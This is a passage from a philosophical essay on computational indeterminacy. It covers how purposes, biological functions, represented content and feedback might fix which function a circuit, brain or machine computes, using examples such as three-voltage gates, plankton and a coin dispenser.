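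Rapaport is right about what it takes to carry out a procedure, since the spreadsheet gives the same result whether or not its user knows that the result is a sum. But Hill's definition also bears on what counts as success, which the steps alone don't settle. In another of Rescorla's examples, a program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers receives the numerals 115 and 20 and prints 5. This is correct in base ten. In base 13 the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. Someone who wants greatest common divisors can therefore reject the base-13 reading after one trial, unless the programmer has told the machine which base to use. Without that aim, the program simply computes some other function on the base-13 reading.

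Rapaport accepts that a program intended to compute one function may compute another, and adds that it may be logically impossible to determine which function it is supposed to compute. He and Hill therefore disagree less about the facts than about whether the definition of an algorithm should include its goal. Neither definition explains what gives a program its goal.

A purpose also leaves some choices open, because it can decide between two readings only if someone's success depends on which one they follow. Suppose engineers connect two seat belts to the gate that we can read as AND or OR, with a high voltage for a fastened belt, and attach a lamp to the output. One driver calls high "true" and takes a lit lamp to mean that both belts are fastened. Another calls low "true" and takes a dark lamp to mean that at least one belt is unfastened. They always agree about the belts and set off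 on the same occasions. The task settles that a high voltage means "fastened", but not which voltage to call "true". The choice of reading does matter for Alice and Bob, because their customers go home with different numbers of apples.

The philosopher Paul Schweizer gives purposes a larger role. He accepts that a physical system can be mapped onto very many abstract computations, and holds that people select one by the norms they apply when they use the system. On this view, a calculator adds because we treat it as something that ought to give sums, and we send it for repair when it doesn't. This fits the way people treat machines and explains how a machine can make a mistake. But if our norms select the computation, a system that nobody uses has no selected computation. Schweizer can accept this about rocks, but a computationalist can't accept it about brains unless norms or functions of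 some other kind apply to them.

### Finding the intended reading and making it the intended one

Context can help us discover which reading someone intended, and it can also help determine what they intended in the first place. These roles are easy to confuse because the same facts often play both. If Alice wrote "up = 0" on her box, a stranger can learn her convention from the note, and writing it may also have been how she adopted the convention.

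The spy's message shows that a text can have an intended reading that nobody can recover. If the spy wrote TEA and then burned the key, nobody could ever work out from WPU that the message was TEA and not PIE, but it would still have been TEA. A text can also have a unique sensible reading that nobody intended. Suppose the wind scratches 40 letters in the sand, which is beyond the unicity distance, and exactly one substitution turns them into good English. We can use the calculation that picks out one key to infer what a sender probably wrote only if there was a sender.

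The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined a wave that leaves a poem on a beach, and argued that without an author the marks would only resemble words. In *Against Confusion* (1988), Hobbs, a researcher in artificial intelligence, replied that they would be words and would mean something. He thought a pocket calculator was better evidence. It displays 169.88 when someone types 1129.35 − 959.47. The calculator has no intentions and its designer never considered that subtraction, but the user may copy the answer onto a tax return and become legally responsible for it.

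The calculator's output has meaning even though no author intended to say that particular thing, but the meaning still depends on purposes, because people designed the calculator to follow conventions for numerals that its users already shared. Hobbs treats interpretation as a function of two arguments, a text and a set of beliefs. He compares critics who call a text hopelessly ambiguous to someone who says that multiplying 2 has no definite result, because it gives 4 in the context of 2 and 10 in the context of 5. Once we state the beliefs, the interpretation may be perfectly definite. He says that whether one set of beliefs has a better claim than another is a separate question. That is the question that matters for the box, because Alice's beliefs and Bob's each give a definite function.

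Rapaport (2002), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, points out that a listener has access only to a speaker's words and gestures, and so has to infer what the speaker means. Later remarks may overturn that inference, and the two then correct any misunderstandings large enough to cause trouble. If Alice borrows Bob's box and reads its lamps as four apples when the order was for three, a short discussion will reveal that he was already using the opposite convention.

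Scientists can gather evidence about devices that can't discuss anything. *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* (Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, 2022) compares choosing between computational descriptions to choosing between physical theories that fit the same data. It argues that the methods used to confirm physical hypotheses can also give scientists rational grounds for selecting one computational description. This is a good defence of the practice of neuroscience, but, like the appeal to simplicity against Kripke's sceptic, it doesn't show that there is a fact about which description is correct.

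The same distinction limits how well Shannon's measure answers Stoica. He could agree that nobody would have grounds to choose one of his enormous decoding keys and still maintain that each picks out a computation that is really there. To answer him, a computationalist must say that a reading needs more than a key that fits. The obvious addition is a purpose that the reading serves, which for a tool comes from its user. One poster in *Downloading Your Consciousness Just Before Death* had written a simulation of a distribution centre whose output was a mass of 1s and 0s. Displayed in the right way, they became dots that stood for cartons on a conveyor and people moving about. The poster agreed that a programmer has an intended interpretation but denied that this eliminates the others. Both claims are true, because cartons are the intended reading only in virtue of a fact about the programmer,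 and that fact leaves the 1s and 0s as open to other readings as before.

The appeal to use therefore explains what the box computes, but computationalists also need to explain what a brain computes. HalfManHalfWit had already said that the box computes whatever its user takes it to compute, so an opponent who replies that Alice's task makes it an adder accepts the argument's starting point. The two sides still disagree about where Alice's task comes from. If her brain is a computer, nobody uses it to fill orders as she uses the box, and a neuroscientist's reasons for describing it as adding can't be what makes her want a sum. So if a purpose fixes the reading of a brain, it would have to be one that needs no user, such as a biological function.

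## How biological function and represented content could fix a computation

A heart is for pumping blood, even though nobody uses it the way Alice uses her box to fill orders. Philosophers call this kind of purpose a teleofunction. If parts of a brain have teleofunctions too, a computationalist can say that a brain computes whatever it is supposed to compute, and that it doesn't need a user to read its states.

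### Functions from natural selection

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which inherited similar hearts, so the pumping partly explains why animals have hearts today. The noise doesn't explain this, because it only accompanied the pumping. On a common account of teleofunction, a body part's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved parts of that kind. For an artefact, a designer's plan can take the place of selection.

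Fresco, Artiga and Wolf require any theory of function to separate functions from lucky side effects, help explain why a part exists, and allow for malfunction. The last requirement matters to the dispute about Kripke's sceptic because selection gives a sense in which a purely physical process can go wrong. A heart that stops is defective even if nobody designed it, because it belongs to a line of hearts that survived by pumping. Feser, by contrast, assumed that only a mind could set the standard by which a machine counts as broken.

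We could perhaps use biological function to argue that part of Alice's brain has failed if she answers 5 to 68 + 57, but not to show that she has a reason to answer 125. Evolutionary history is also finite, like Alice's past sums, so a quus-like function that agrees with addition for every number her ancestors dealt with would fit that history equally well.

*Should Physical Computation be Understood Mechanistically* quotes Piccinini's definition of a physical computer as a mechanism whose teleological function is to manipulate a "medium-independent vehicle" according to a rule. A vehicle is a physical state that serves as a symbol, and it is medium-independent if the rule could apply equally well to voltages, water pressures or anything else whose states differ in the right ways. Putnam's rock has no teleological function, so it doesn't compute on this definition, however well its states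 match those of an automaton. But the definition alone does not determine which mathematical function a computer computes.

### A circuit with three levels

Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* introduced the circuits with three voltage levels that have become the standard test for theories of this kind. In the version that drives a robotic arm, each input and the output can be low (1–2 volts), medium (3–4 volts) or high (5–6 volts).

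| Inputs | Output | Angle of the arm | Output if medium counts as 1 | Output if medium counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both low | low | under 45 degrees | 0 | 0 |
| both high | high | over 90 degrees | 1 | 1 |
| any other pair | medium | 45 to 90 degrees | 1 | 0 |

Low always counts as 0 and high as 1, so the circuit is an OR gate if we group medium with high and an AND gate if we group medium with low. If we keep medium as a third value, the circuit computes a function whose truth table has nine rows. The output matches the inputs when they are the same and is medium when they differ.

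Piccinini thinks that what a system does in its surroundings can help decide between such descriptions, but he includes only the immediate surroundings. These are devices such as keyboards for an ordinary computer, and sensory receptors and muscle fibres for a nervous system. Harbecke and Shagrir (2019), in *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations*, quote his comparison with plants. A plant absorbs many kinds of radiation, most of which do little for it. To find which matter for photosynthesis, we have to know which outside events cause which events in the plant, and what those lead to.

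This approach is limited because we have to choose where to divide the arm's positions, just as we do with the voltages. An angle of 60 degrees counts as movement if we draw the line at 45 degrees but not if we draw it at 90. In his 2022 book, Shagrir adds that the parts connecting the circuit to the arm are irrelevant. If an engineer replaced them with quite different parts and the arm moved as before, we would say that the circuit was computing the same thing.

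Harbecke and Shagrir also describe a man who directs aircraft on the ground. He raises one arm when he hears a beep in one earphone and both arms when he hears beeps in both. At an airport, pilots move forward only if he raises both arms, so he computes AND. On an aircraft carrier, helicopter pilots lift off if he raises either arm or both, so he computes OR. His ears, brain and arms do the same thing in both places.

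Piccinini has a reasonable answer to this example. The man raises as many arms as he hears beeps, so on this description he computes the same three-valued function at the airport and on the carrier. Only the pilots' responses to the number of arms differ. The example is also a poor model for a brain, because the pilots follow conventions that people agreed on.

### The maximal task

The three-valued description fits Piccinini's rule that a system usually performs its maximal task, using every difference its parts respond to. Fresco and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the rule. The part of a processor that does arithmetic typically has more inputs than it needs to select among its operations, so in many contexts it does less than it could. And natural selection doesn't guarantee an optimal design, so we can't assume an animal uses every difference its nerve cells can register.

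Shagrir objects that the rule would make it very hard for two systems to compute the same thing. Suppose Mary and Paul both judge depth by comparing the images in their two eyes, and their visual systems go through the same steps, but one of Mary's neurons has three stable states while the corresponding neuron in Paul has two. Shagrir argues that a theory of vision should still describe them the same way, because the extra state plays no part in how Mary judges depth. If every such difference counted, scientists could hardly generalise from one person to another.

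The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo accepts that devices with different numbers of stable states are never computationally equivalent. He thinks this is the right result because a device with three states can carry out more functions than a device with two. But if a sensor does its job by computing AND, the explanation of how it does that job is the same whether or not it could have done something else.

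Computationalists have a further reason to side with Shagrir. Their objection to the identity theory was that creatures with different nervous systems can share a pain. If an extra state in a single neuron changed the computation, two people would almost never carry out the same computation, and the objection would apply to computationalism too. A defender of the maximal task could reply that Mary and Paul share a coarser computation, but would then have to explain why the coarser computation matters.

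### Plankton that feed and scatter

Fresco and colleagues look for the answer in what a system does for the whole organism in its environment. Fresco had earlier called this a "long-arm" strategy, in contrast to Piccinini's, which has a shorter reach. Their example is an imaginary plankton with two light receptors. For each receptor, light below 50 micromoles of photons per square metre per second counts as none, 300 to 800 as dim, and more than 1,000 as bright. The plankton drifts if neither receptor gets light, swims upwards if both get bright light, and otherwise moves sideways. Its behaviour therefore has the same pattern as the arm's.

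Suppose the plankton's food is near the surface. To feed, it has to swim upwards, which it does only when both receptors get bright light. Fresco and colleagues conclude that in this context its visual system computes AND. Now suppose many others of its species nearby are competing for the same food. Any movement other than drifting helps it get away from them, and it makes such a movement whenever either receptor gets any light. In this context the same system computes OR. Selection might have favoured the system first for feeding and later for dispersal, without any change in how it works.

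In both contexts, the function depends on effects outside the animal's body. Fresco and colleagues do not think we always need to look that far. They distinguish two ways of looking further, which they illustrate with the amygdala, a part of the brain that processes emotions. One is to follow causes and effects further from the system, for example from activity in the visual cortex back to the light receptors in the eye. The other is to look beyond the organism, to a large shape in front of it or, further still, to a bear. On the output side, activity in the amygdala may contribute to leg muscle contractions, to running, and to an escape from the bear.

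Their rule is to start inside the system and look outside only if more than one candidate remains. In either place, we should consider nearer effects before more distant ones. Some devices need no outside help. Fresco and colleagues mention the majority function, which outputs whichever value most of its inputs have. With three inputs, it is its own dual, like NOT.

The plankton example shows how a purpose could decide between groupings without a user, but feeding may not clearly favour AND. Fresco and colleagues describe the plankton's sideways movement in dim light as random exploration. If exploring helps it find food, the difference between drifting and moving sideways also matters for feeding, and the three-valued description would fit better than AND. Fresco and colleagues could remove this difficulty by stipulating that sideways movement never leads to food. For a real animal, biologists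 would have to find out which differences in movement had affected survival.

The proposal also deals only with grouping. Fresco and colleagues acknowledge that we can still swap the labels after choosing a grouping. In the feeding case, the plankton's way of life may explain why no light and dim light count as the same symbol, but not why bright light means 1. With the labels reversed, the system computes OR even when it is looking for food. This doesn't matter to those who, like Piccinini, think that relabelling never creates a second computation. But for anyone who thinks that Alice and Bob found two computations in one box, the proposal still leaves the choice of labels open.

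A single system may also have more than one function at a time. If a plankton were in a crowd just below a rich supply of food, its visual system would compute both AND and OR. Fresco and colleagues accept this possibility. It is harmless for plankton, but a computationalist who adopted the proposal would have to ask whether a brain with two such functions had two minds. The proposal rules out most interpretations of what a brain computes, because they have never helped anyone survive, but it may leave more than one.

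### Consumers, migrants and a duplicate without a history

Copeland objected that facts about the plankton's own parts may be enough to settle how its output levels should be grouped, without looking outside the animal. Suppose the visual system's output goes to a consumer, another part of the animal that uses it. If the consumer becomes active only when the output is above the level for sideways movement, it treats the two lower levels alike and uses the system as an AND gate. If it becomes active whenever the output is above the level for drifting, it uses the system as an OR gate.

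Fresco and colleagues agree that we should stop there if the consumer's own computation is settled. But they add that it might not be. The consumer might, for example, fit both XOR and its dual, which is true when both inputs have the same value. They think we might then still have to look at the animal's life in the wild.

This reply seems too cautious. XOR and its dual differ only in their labels, but we can find out which inputs the consumer treats alike by measuring its threshold, without labelling its states. The problem would be passed on only if the consumer also had three levels that we could group in more than one way. Consumers are therefore a better answer to grouping indeterminacy than Fresco and colleagues allow, at least in animals that have parts with suitable thresholds.

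Hemmo and Shenker raised a different difficulty. Suppose half of the plankton move to another continent, where the consumer still helps them to survive but no longer uses the visual system's output. According to Fresco and colleagues, the visual system computes AND in the old environment and nothing in the new one, although the plankton's physical structure hasn't changed. They accept this because they hold that there is no actual computation outside a functional context. Harbecke and Shagrir reach a similar verdict about a retina transplanted into a heat detector, where it merely passes on small quantities of heat. Even if it received the same light and produced the same signals as before, they don't think it would still be computing.

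The conclusion is easier to accept for plankton and retinas than for a mind. If pain consisted in carrying out a certain computation, and moving to a new environment could end that computation without changing the brain, the move could end the pain.

Shagrir's objection concerns history. Imagine a plankton with only the first consumer, which uses the visual system as an AND gate. By chance, an exact copy of the second consumer appears inside it. Fresco and colleagues call the copy a "Swamp-consumer", which recalls the philosopher Donald Davidson's story of lightning creating a duplicate of him in a swamp. The plankton is now physically identical to one in which both consumers evolved, but its visual system still has only the function of computing AND, because no ancestor benefited from the second consumer.

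Fresco and colleagues accept that two physically identical animals can therefore differ in what they compute. But they add that the visual system can acquire the second function during the animal's life if the new consumer regularly uses it and the animal benefits. This matters for humans too, because Alice's ancestors didn't use numbers to sell fruit, and whatever function her brain has in adding up orders probably depends on what she learned.

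A computationalist who relied on this theory would have to accept the stranger conclusion that an exact duplicate of Alice, formed by chance, would not have a mind. The duplicate would talk as she does and hand over three apples for an order of two and one, but its brain would have no functions yet, so it would compute nothing. Defining a part's function by what it contributes to the organism now would avoid this conclusion, because the duplicate would have the same functions as Alice. But it would then be harder to say why a useful accident isn't a function.

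### Which effect is the function

An appeal to functions doesn't help if functions are as indeterminate as computations. The heart beats, which moves blood, which brings oxygen and nutrients to the cells, which keeps the animal alive. Selection favoured hearts because of the whole chain. The philosopher Justin Garson holds that only the nearest effect is the function, so the function of a heart is to beat. If he is right, finding food and avoiding competitors are not functions of the plankton's visual system. Its function would presumably be to produce certain signals in response to light, which leaves all three groupings open.

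Fresco and colleagues reply that biologists routinely attribute more distant functions to body parts, and Garson himself admits that he is proposing a change in this practice. They add that a part can have many functions, even if some are more important than others. The function that settles what a system computes need not be the most important one, and can be whichever one removes the indeterminacy.

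The second point makes the theory look too flexible. If two distant functions would remove the indeterminacy in different ways, we need a reason to choose one beyond the fact that it would give us an answer. Fresco and colleagues can say that the system then computes both functions, but this gives up on a single answer.

Their third point, that we attribute functions partly to explain why a part exists, is better. Knowing that the pancreas releases insulin tells us very little about why animals have one unless we also know that insulin helps to regulate blood sugar. If a part's distant effects explain why it is there, Garson needs a strong reason to deny that they are functions. This is a good defence of distant functions in general, but it does not establish that there is always a fact about which distant effect matters. For example, selection might have favoured the amygdala for responding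 to bears or to anything large.

### What the states represent

On the semantic view of computation, what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. Shagrir uses the three-level circuits to argue for this view. When scientists say what such a system computes, they usually mean only one of the automata it implements, the one relevant to its task. Something must therefore determine which automaton that is. Since all of them fit the system's internal workings, he concludes that the content of its states determines it.

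Suppose the circuit is part of a sensor. If a low output represents apples and a medium or high output represents oranges, then medium and high count as the same value, and the sensor computes OR. If both low and medium represent apples, it computes AND. We could replace apples and oranges with circles and squares, and the sensor would compute the same function. Only whether the contents are the same or different matters, so Shagrir can agree that a calculator doesn't change its computation when its user stops counting votes and starts counting apples.

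In 2001 Shagrir argued by elimination that content fixes which computation a system performs. He ruled out the system's internal properties and the devices that carry signals in and out of it. He argued that this left features of the environment and conscious experiences that correlate with the system's states, both of which we associate with content. But an organism can depend on a feature of its environment without representing it, as plankton can depend on food near the surface. The elimination therefore doesn't rule out biological function as an alternative to content.

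In his 2022 book, Shagrir replies to this rival that someone has to show that wider functions can fix the computation, though he doesn't claim that they never could. If a large arm movement reaches apples and a medium one doesn't, we seem to have a reason to separate large from medium. But the medium movement might turn out to reach small apples. The plankton's sideways movements raise a similar doubt, and Fresco and colleagues assume without argument that nature provides a correct way of sorting the plankton's movements into kinds.

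Shagrir also describes a circuit in which content and function conflict. A medium or high output represents oranges and a low output represents apples, but the arm moves only when the output is high. We need OR to explain how the system sorts fruit and AND to explain how it moves the arm. Shagrir thinks that scientists would classify the system by what it represents, because many of the tasks they study are like edge detection. The example doesn't support that preference, since each description explains something that the other doesn't. It also doesn't explain why a medium output represents oranges, if the system behaves the same way when the output is low.

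Fresco and colleagues disagree with the semantic view and argue that function is enough to fix a computation, without represented content. Hearts and wings have functions but don't represent anything. Even philosophers who base representation on function usually add a further condition, such as that the system can track the same distant object using different cues. If function alone can decide between groupings, the semantic view loses one of its main attractions.

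A computationalist who accepts the semantic view risks circularity. If Alice's thoughts are about numbers because of what her brain computes, it would be circular to say that her brain performs that computation because its states are about numbers. Shagrir avoids the circle by doubting that computation explains how the mind fits into nature, and by allowing that something non-semantic, such as causes or functions, may explain content. This is consistent, but then the causes or functions give a thought its meaning, rather than the computation, and they also help determine what the computation is.

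### Shagrir's challenge to Egan

The semantic view conflicts with Egan's 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, which treats all content except mathematical values as a gloss. If more specific content determined which function a system computes, the computation would also be partly a gloss. But Egan holds that computational structures are as real as maps and written texts.

Shagrir challenges her with a single gate, S, whose output is high when at least one input is high. In each of two different machines, a gate of this kind connects two pressure sensors to a robotic arm.

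| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| A pressed sensor gives | high voltage | low voltage |
| The arm moves when the output is | high | low |
| The arm therefore moves when | either sensor is pressed | both sensors are pressed |

We would explain the first arm's movements by saying that S computes OR, and the second arm's by saying that S computes AND. The gate is the same, so something outside it must make the difference. Shagrir answers that a high voltage represents pressure in the first machine and a low voltage represents it in the second. He adds that Egan can't avoid the problem by saying that OR and AND are the same computation. A theory that didn't distinguish them would leave out mathematical values, and these would become a gloss too.

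In the *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the difference is causal. The sensors in the two machines send different voltages to S when something presses them. How S reacts to a given voltage depends on its internal organisation, and which voltage it receives depends on how pressure affects the sensors. None of these facts is about what represents what. Saying that a high voltage represents pressure doesn't explain the arm's movement, though we may find it natural to say so. She thinks that specifying how S responds to each input leaves nothing about its computation indeterminate.

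Egan and Shagrir agree that the gate has the same causal organisation in both machines and that facts outside it help explain the difference in behaviour. They disagree about whether these facts count as content, and whether content explains anything that the causes don't already explain. Their disagreement is narrower than it seems, because in the examples in his 2001 paper Shagrir assumed that a mental state represents whatever regularly causes it. On that assumption, "high voltage represents pressure" means little more than that pressure regularly causes high voltage, which Egan accepts.

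The difference becomes clearer when a sensor fails. Suppose the left sensor in the first machine jams and sends a high voltage although nothing is touching it, and the arm moves. On Shagrir's view, we can say that the gate correctly computed OR from a false report. Egan can say that the high voltage caused the movement, but to say that the report was false, she needs a standard for what a high voltage ought to indicate. She could call this standard part of the gloss or take it from the sensor's function. The second option would bring her position close to that of Fresco and colleagues.

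Neither of them has shown what makes OR the correct description of the first machine. The causal facts establish that its arm moves when either sensor is pressed and stays still when neither is. If we let "not pressed" and "still" be 1, the function is AND. Content doesn't help either. If a high output represents pressure on the left or the right, a low output represents no pressure on the left and no pressure on the right. To get OR, we have to decide that the presence of pressure is 1 and its absence is 0. The two drivers with the seat-belt lamp made this choice differently, and it had no effect on what they did.

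Content might do more for grouping, since it could settle whether a medium voltage belongs with high or low. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies make a similar point against Egan, arguing that content can't be a mere addition to the theory because neuroscientists can't identify which physical structures in the brain are the vehicles without assigning content to them. Egan can accept this if it is true only of how scientists find the vehicles, because content might be a guide to structures that would be there anyway. Mace and Roskies need the stronger claim that only content makes one set of structures the right one.

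Vision science offers both sides some support. Rescorla, in *Gualtiero Piccinini's Physical Computation*, notes that perceptual psychologists describe how the visual system estimates the shapes, sizes and colours of distant objects from sensory stimulation. He argues that we can't fully understand such computations without considering what they represent. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) likewise argues, against Egan, that content plays a real role in explanation in some areas of neuroscience.

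But the explanation of edge detection that Harbecke and Shagrir discuss relies heavily on a fact about the world. According to Marr and his colleague Ellen Hildreth, the early visual system picks out places where the brightness of the image changes sharply. This method finds edges because, in our environment, such changes usually come from the boundaries of objects, shadows or differently coloured surfaces. Egan can accept all of this. She would deny only that we must also say the brain's states represent edges to explain why the method succeeds.

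### Whether content makes a difference to behaviour

Egan's reply draws on a widely shared idea that computation is insensitive to content. A calculator responds to the physical form of its symbols and would go through the same steps if they stood for something else or for nothing. Some philosophers infer that the content of our thoughts doesn't influence what we do. This is hard to believe, since Alice seems to hand over three apples because she thinks the customer ordered three.

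In *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) accept that computation is insensitive to content but argue that content can still be causally relevant, because a single physical state can realise several formal structures at once. They do not take a position on exactly how mental causes relate to physical causes.

Shagrir's 2022 book distinguishes what a process responds to from what makes it a process of a certain kind. The three-level circuit responds only to voltages, but content may determine whether medium and high voltages count as the same symbol, and therefore whether the circuit computes OR. If the computation explains the circuit's behaviour, content contributes to the explanation without acting on the circuit.

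A skeptic about content's influence will say that this contribution is too small. If a medium output had represented apples instead of oranges, and the circuit's wiring had stayed the same, the arm would have moved the same way. The change in content would have affected only which computation we cite to explain the movement. A defender can answer that the wiring would probably have been different too, because engineers, learning and natural selection tend to connect states to actions that suit what they represent. In that case, the history that gave the states their content also helps to explain why the arm moves when it does.

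## Whether a computing system can supply the purpose that fixes its reading

A brain may get its purposes from natural selection, but a computer has no ancestors, and people design and program it for their own reasons. Whether it can have a purpose of its own involves three separate questions. Can a program state what it is for? Can a physical machine that runs programs have a purpose, so that some of what it does counts as failure? Must the facts that give it a purpose lie inside it? Saying that any purpose a computer has belongs to the people who made it treats these as one question. A cookbook states what each recipe is for, but we don't say the book itself has the purpose of making dinner. Facts outside an object can also determine what it is. For example, a coin is genuine because a mint issued it, so a perfect forgery is still fake even though it contains the same metal.

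### Stating the purpose in the program

Hill made the goal part of an algorithm, while Rapaport thought a program could do without one. Rapaport credits his colleague Stuart Shapiro with a compromise in which the programmer writes the purpose, and everything it depends on, into the program as preconditions and postconditions. These state what must be true before the program runs and what will be true when it ends. One of Rapaport's examples is a recipe for hollandaise sauce that works on Earth but might produce a mess on the Moon. The programmer could restrict the recipe to Earth or write separate instructions for each place, like the cake mixes that reportedly carry special directions for high-altitude Denver.

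The same approach works for the program that finds greatest common divisors. The programming language Common Lisp has a setting for the base in which a machine reads numerals, and that setting determines which internal binary pattern the machine forms from "115". The setting changes what the machine does, unlike a comment for human readers. But the internal pattern is another row of physical states, and someone like Bob could still read every 0 in it as a 1.

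A written purpose also needs some authority over the program. *Computational Intention* discusses a logical definition of the greatest common divisor and a short program for finding it. The definition becomes a specification only when someone gives it "governance" over the program. Otherwise, a mismatch between the two would not show which was wrong.

A machine can check some conditions for itself, but the check may not test the state of the world. Rapaport once watched a robot pick up a block that was slightly out of place and drop it. The program carried on as if nothing had happened. The postcondition "the block is in the gripper" would have helped if the machine had tested it with a pressure sensor. If the program had only confirmed that it had issued the command to grip, the test would have succeeded with the block on the floor. So a purpose stated in a program can affect what the machine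 does, but the machine needs a sensor to connect that statement to the block.

### Adding a translator

Some defenders of computationalism would rather stay with symbols. If a simple translation turns Alice's function into Bob's, perhaps the machine could contain the translation as well. In *Downloading Your Consciousness Just Before Death*, HalfManHalfWit wrote the idea as

f′ = O ∘ f ∘ I

where I translates the inputs, f is addition, O translates the output, and ∘ means that we apply the function on the right first. For Bob's function, I inverts every input digit and O inverts every output digit. HalfManHalfWit objected that I and O are computations too. Anyone who doubted whether the box computed f or f′ must now also ask what makes the added parts compute I and O.

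We can test this objection by building the translator. Inverting a digit takes one NOT gate, so we need four for the switches and three for the lamps. The enlarged box computes x + y + 1 on Alice's reading and x + y on Bob's. The translator swaps their functions but gives us no reason to prefer one reading. HalfManHalfWit was right that more symbol processing of this kind doesn't help.

Rapaport agrees that such a chain has to end. We can understand one set of symbols through another only if we already understand the second, so he argues that we must eventually understand some domain in its own terms, by knowing its parts and how they are related. He calls this syntactic understanding. In an earlier paper, he applied the idea to the brain. Some neurons fire because of outside objects, and others represent concepts that can serve as the meanings of those firings. Since both groups are in one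 brain, the relation between symbol and meaning becomes a relation among neurons.

This may explain why people don't go on asking for interpretations forever. It doesn't explain what makes one interpretation correct, because relations among symbols can fit many subjects, which was Newman's objection. Rapaport's example avoids that objection only because outside objects cause some of the neurons to fire. The chain of translators could also end outside the symbols, in a part that does something with them.

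### The coin dispenser

Suppose Alice's box controls a dispenser that must pay out as many coins as a customer puts in. The dispenser has two slots, each with room for three coins, and the coins in a slot set its two switches. Each lamp is also wired to a lever that releases coins when the lamp is lit. The left lamp's lever releases four coins, the middle lamp's releases two, and the right lamp's releases one. The coins come from a tray that holds seven at the start of each payment.

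| | First slot | Second slot | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Switches or lamps | down, up | up, down | dark, lit, lit |
| Alice's numbers | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Bob's numbers | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If Bob says that the customer put in one coin and then two, and got four back, anyone can prove him wrong by counting the coins. To keep his reading, he must also change how many coins his numbers stand for, so that an input of 1 stands for two coins and an output of 4 stands for three.

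He can do this naturally by counting the empty places in the slots and the coins left in the tray. In the example, the slots have one and two empty places, and four coins are left in the tray. Since (3 − x) + (3 − y) + 1 = 7 − (x + y), his rule holds for every payment. Charlie can keep his reading too, but he needs a list on which an output of 6 stands for three coins and an output of 4 stands for one, and his numbers don't count anything in the machine.

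Bob's original claim conflicted with Alice's, and it was false. His revised claim describes the same facts as Alice's in different words, because the two now agree about every coin and about which payments would be wrong. HalfManHalfWit could say that nobody doubted the facts about the coins, and that the lamps may still stand for either number. But very little now depends on which number we choose, as with the two drivers who read the seat-belt lamp differently.

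The choice isn't entirely free either. If someone puts eight coins in the tray, the same lamps release three but five stay behind, so Bob's 4 is no longer the number left. The lamps control how many coins leave, but the number that stay also depends on how many were there. Bob can instead read the lamps as "seven minus the number paid", which remains correct however full the tray is, but he is then describing the payment indirectly.

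The dispenser is a consumer that acts on the lamps' states without interpreting them. HalfManHalfWit said much the same about a robot that moves towards light, and concluded that the robot didn't need a homunculus. HalfManHalfWit saw this as a difference between robots and people, but it also shows how the translator regress could stop, because a lever that moves when current reaches it doesn't need another device to interpret the current.

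However, the levers settle only what the machine does, and I described it as a machine that *must* return the same number of coins.

The engineer set that requirement. If a lever sticks and only two coins come out, the customer will call this a fault, but a dishonest owner who wanted the machine to keep a coin now and then could say it was working perfectly. Kripke's programmer likewise regarded a machine whose wires melted as working properly.

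### A machine that corrects itself

Suppose the engineer adds a counter to the chute and a circuit that compares its count with the number of coins put in. If the chute's count is lower, the circuit releases more coins, one at a time, until the two numbers are equal. If a lever sticks, the circuit makes up the difference without anyone noticing the fault.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined purpose in a way that covers this machine. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. In negative feedback, the gap between a system's present state and its goal controls what the system does next,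 so that the gap shrinks.

Rosenblueth and colleagues held that only some machines are purposeful. People design a clock for a purpose, but its movement is not directed towards a final condition. A gun's user may aim at something, but hitting it is not intrinsic to how the gun works. They thought that a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism did have an intrinsic purpose. By this test, Alice's box by itself is like the gun, and the dispenser with the comparing circuit is like the torpedo.

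Their account has an important advantage in the dispute about labels, because whether an error shrinks or grows doesn't depend on which voltage anyone calls 1. If the engineer connected the circuit the wrong way round, one coin too many would cause it to release another, and so on until the tray was empty. The account also allows for failure. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light but overshoots, so that each correction is larger than the last and it misses its goal. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

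The weak point is Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's definition of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". This seems to make purpose depend on an interpreter again. They admitted that the phrase was vague, but replied that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. When we drink, for example, we choose to bring the glass to our mouth, not which muscles to contract. That may be true of people, but it doesn't establish a similar fact about torpedoes.

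An experiment provides a better defence. If someone takes a coin out of the chute before it reaches the counter, the circuit releases another. Interfering this way shows which condition the machine restores, and the result doesn't depend on who interprets it.

Feedback can give a machine a goal that involves the state of its sensors, but something else has to connect that goal to the world. Suppose a bent coin bounces, so the counter registers it twice. The circuit stops after two coins, with no error left to correct, and the customer is one coin short. The machine works by making two counts equal, and it has done that. We can say it failed only if we have a reason to think its goal concerns coins rather than counts. A torpedo that steers by sound and hits a noisy decoy raises the same problem.

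### Müller's paradox of intentions

Müller thinks that only something with intentions could make that connection. The difficult half of his dilemma for computationalists concerns a machine whose symbols mean nothing to it at first.

Müller accepts that such machines exist. The philosopher John Haugeland held that we can make sense of a computer as running a program only if its processor responds to the instructions as meaningful. Müller replies with Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and acting in accordance with one. A vending machine acts in accordance with a rule when it drops a can after someone inserts coins and presses a button. A computer does the same kind of thing, however long its program is.

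To acquire a meaningful symbol, the machine must attach it to one thing. Müller argues that causes alone can't do this. The metal gold is among the causes of people's use of the word "gold", but so are jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. Following Putnam's later work, he says the word stands for the metal partly because speakers want to refer to it. A machine without meaningful states has no wants, interests or attention, so it can't use them to get its first meaningful symbol.

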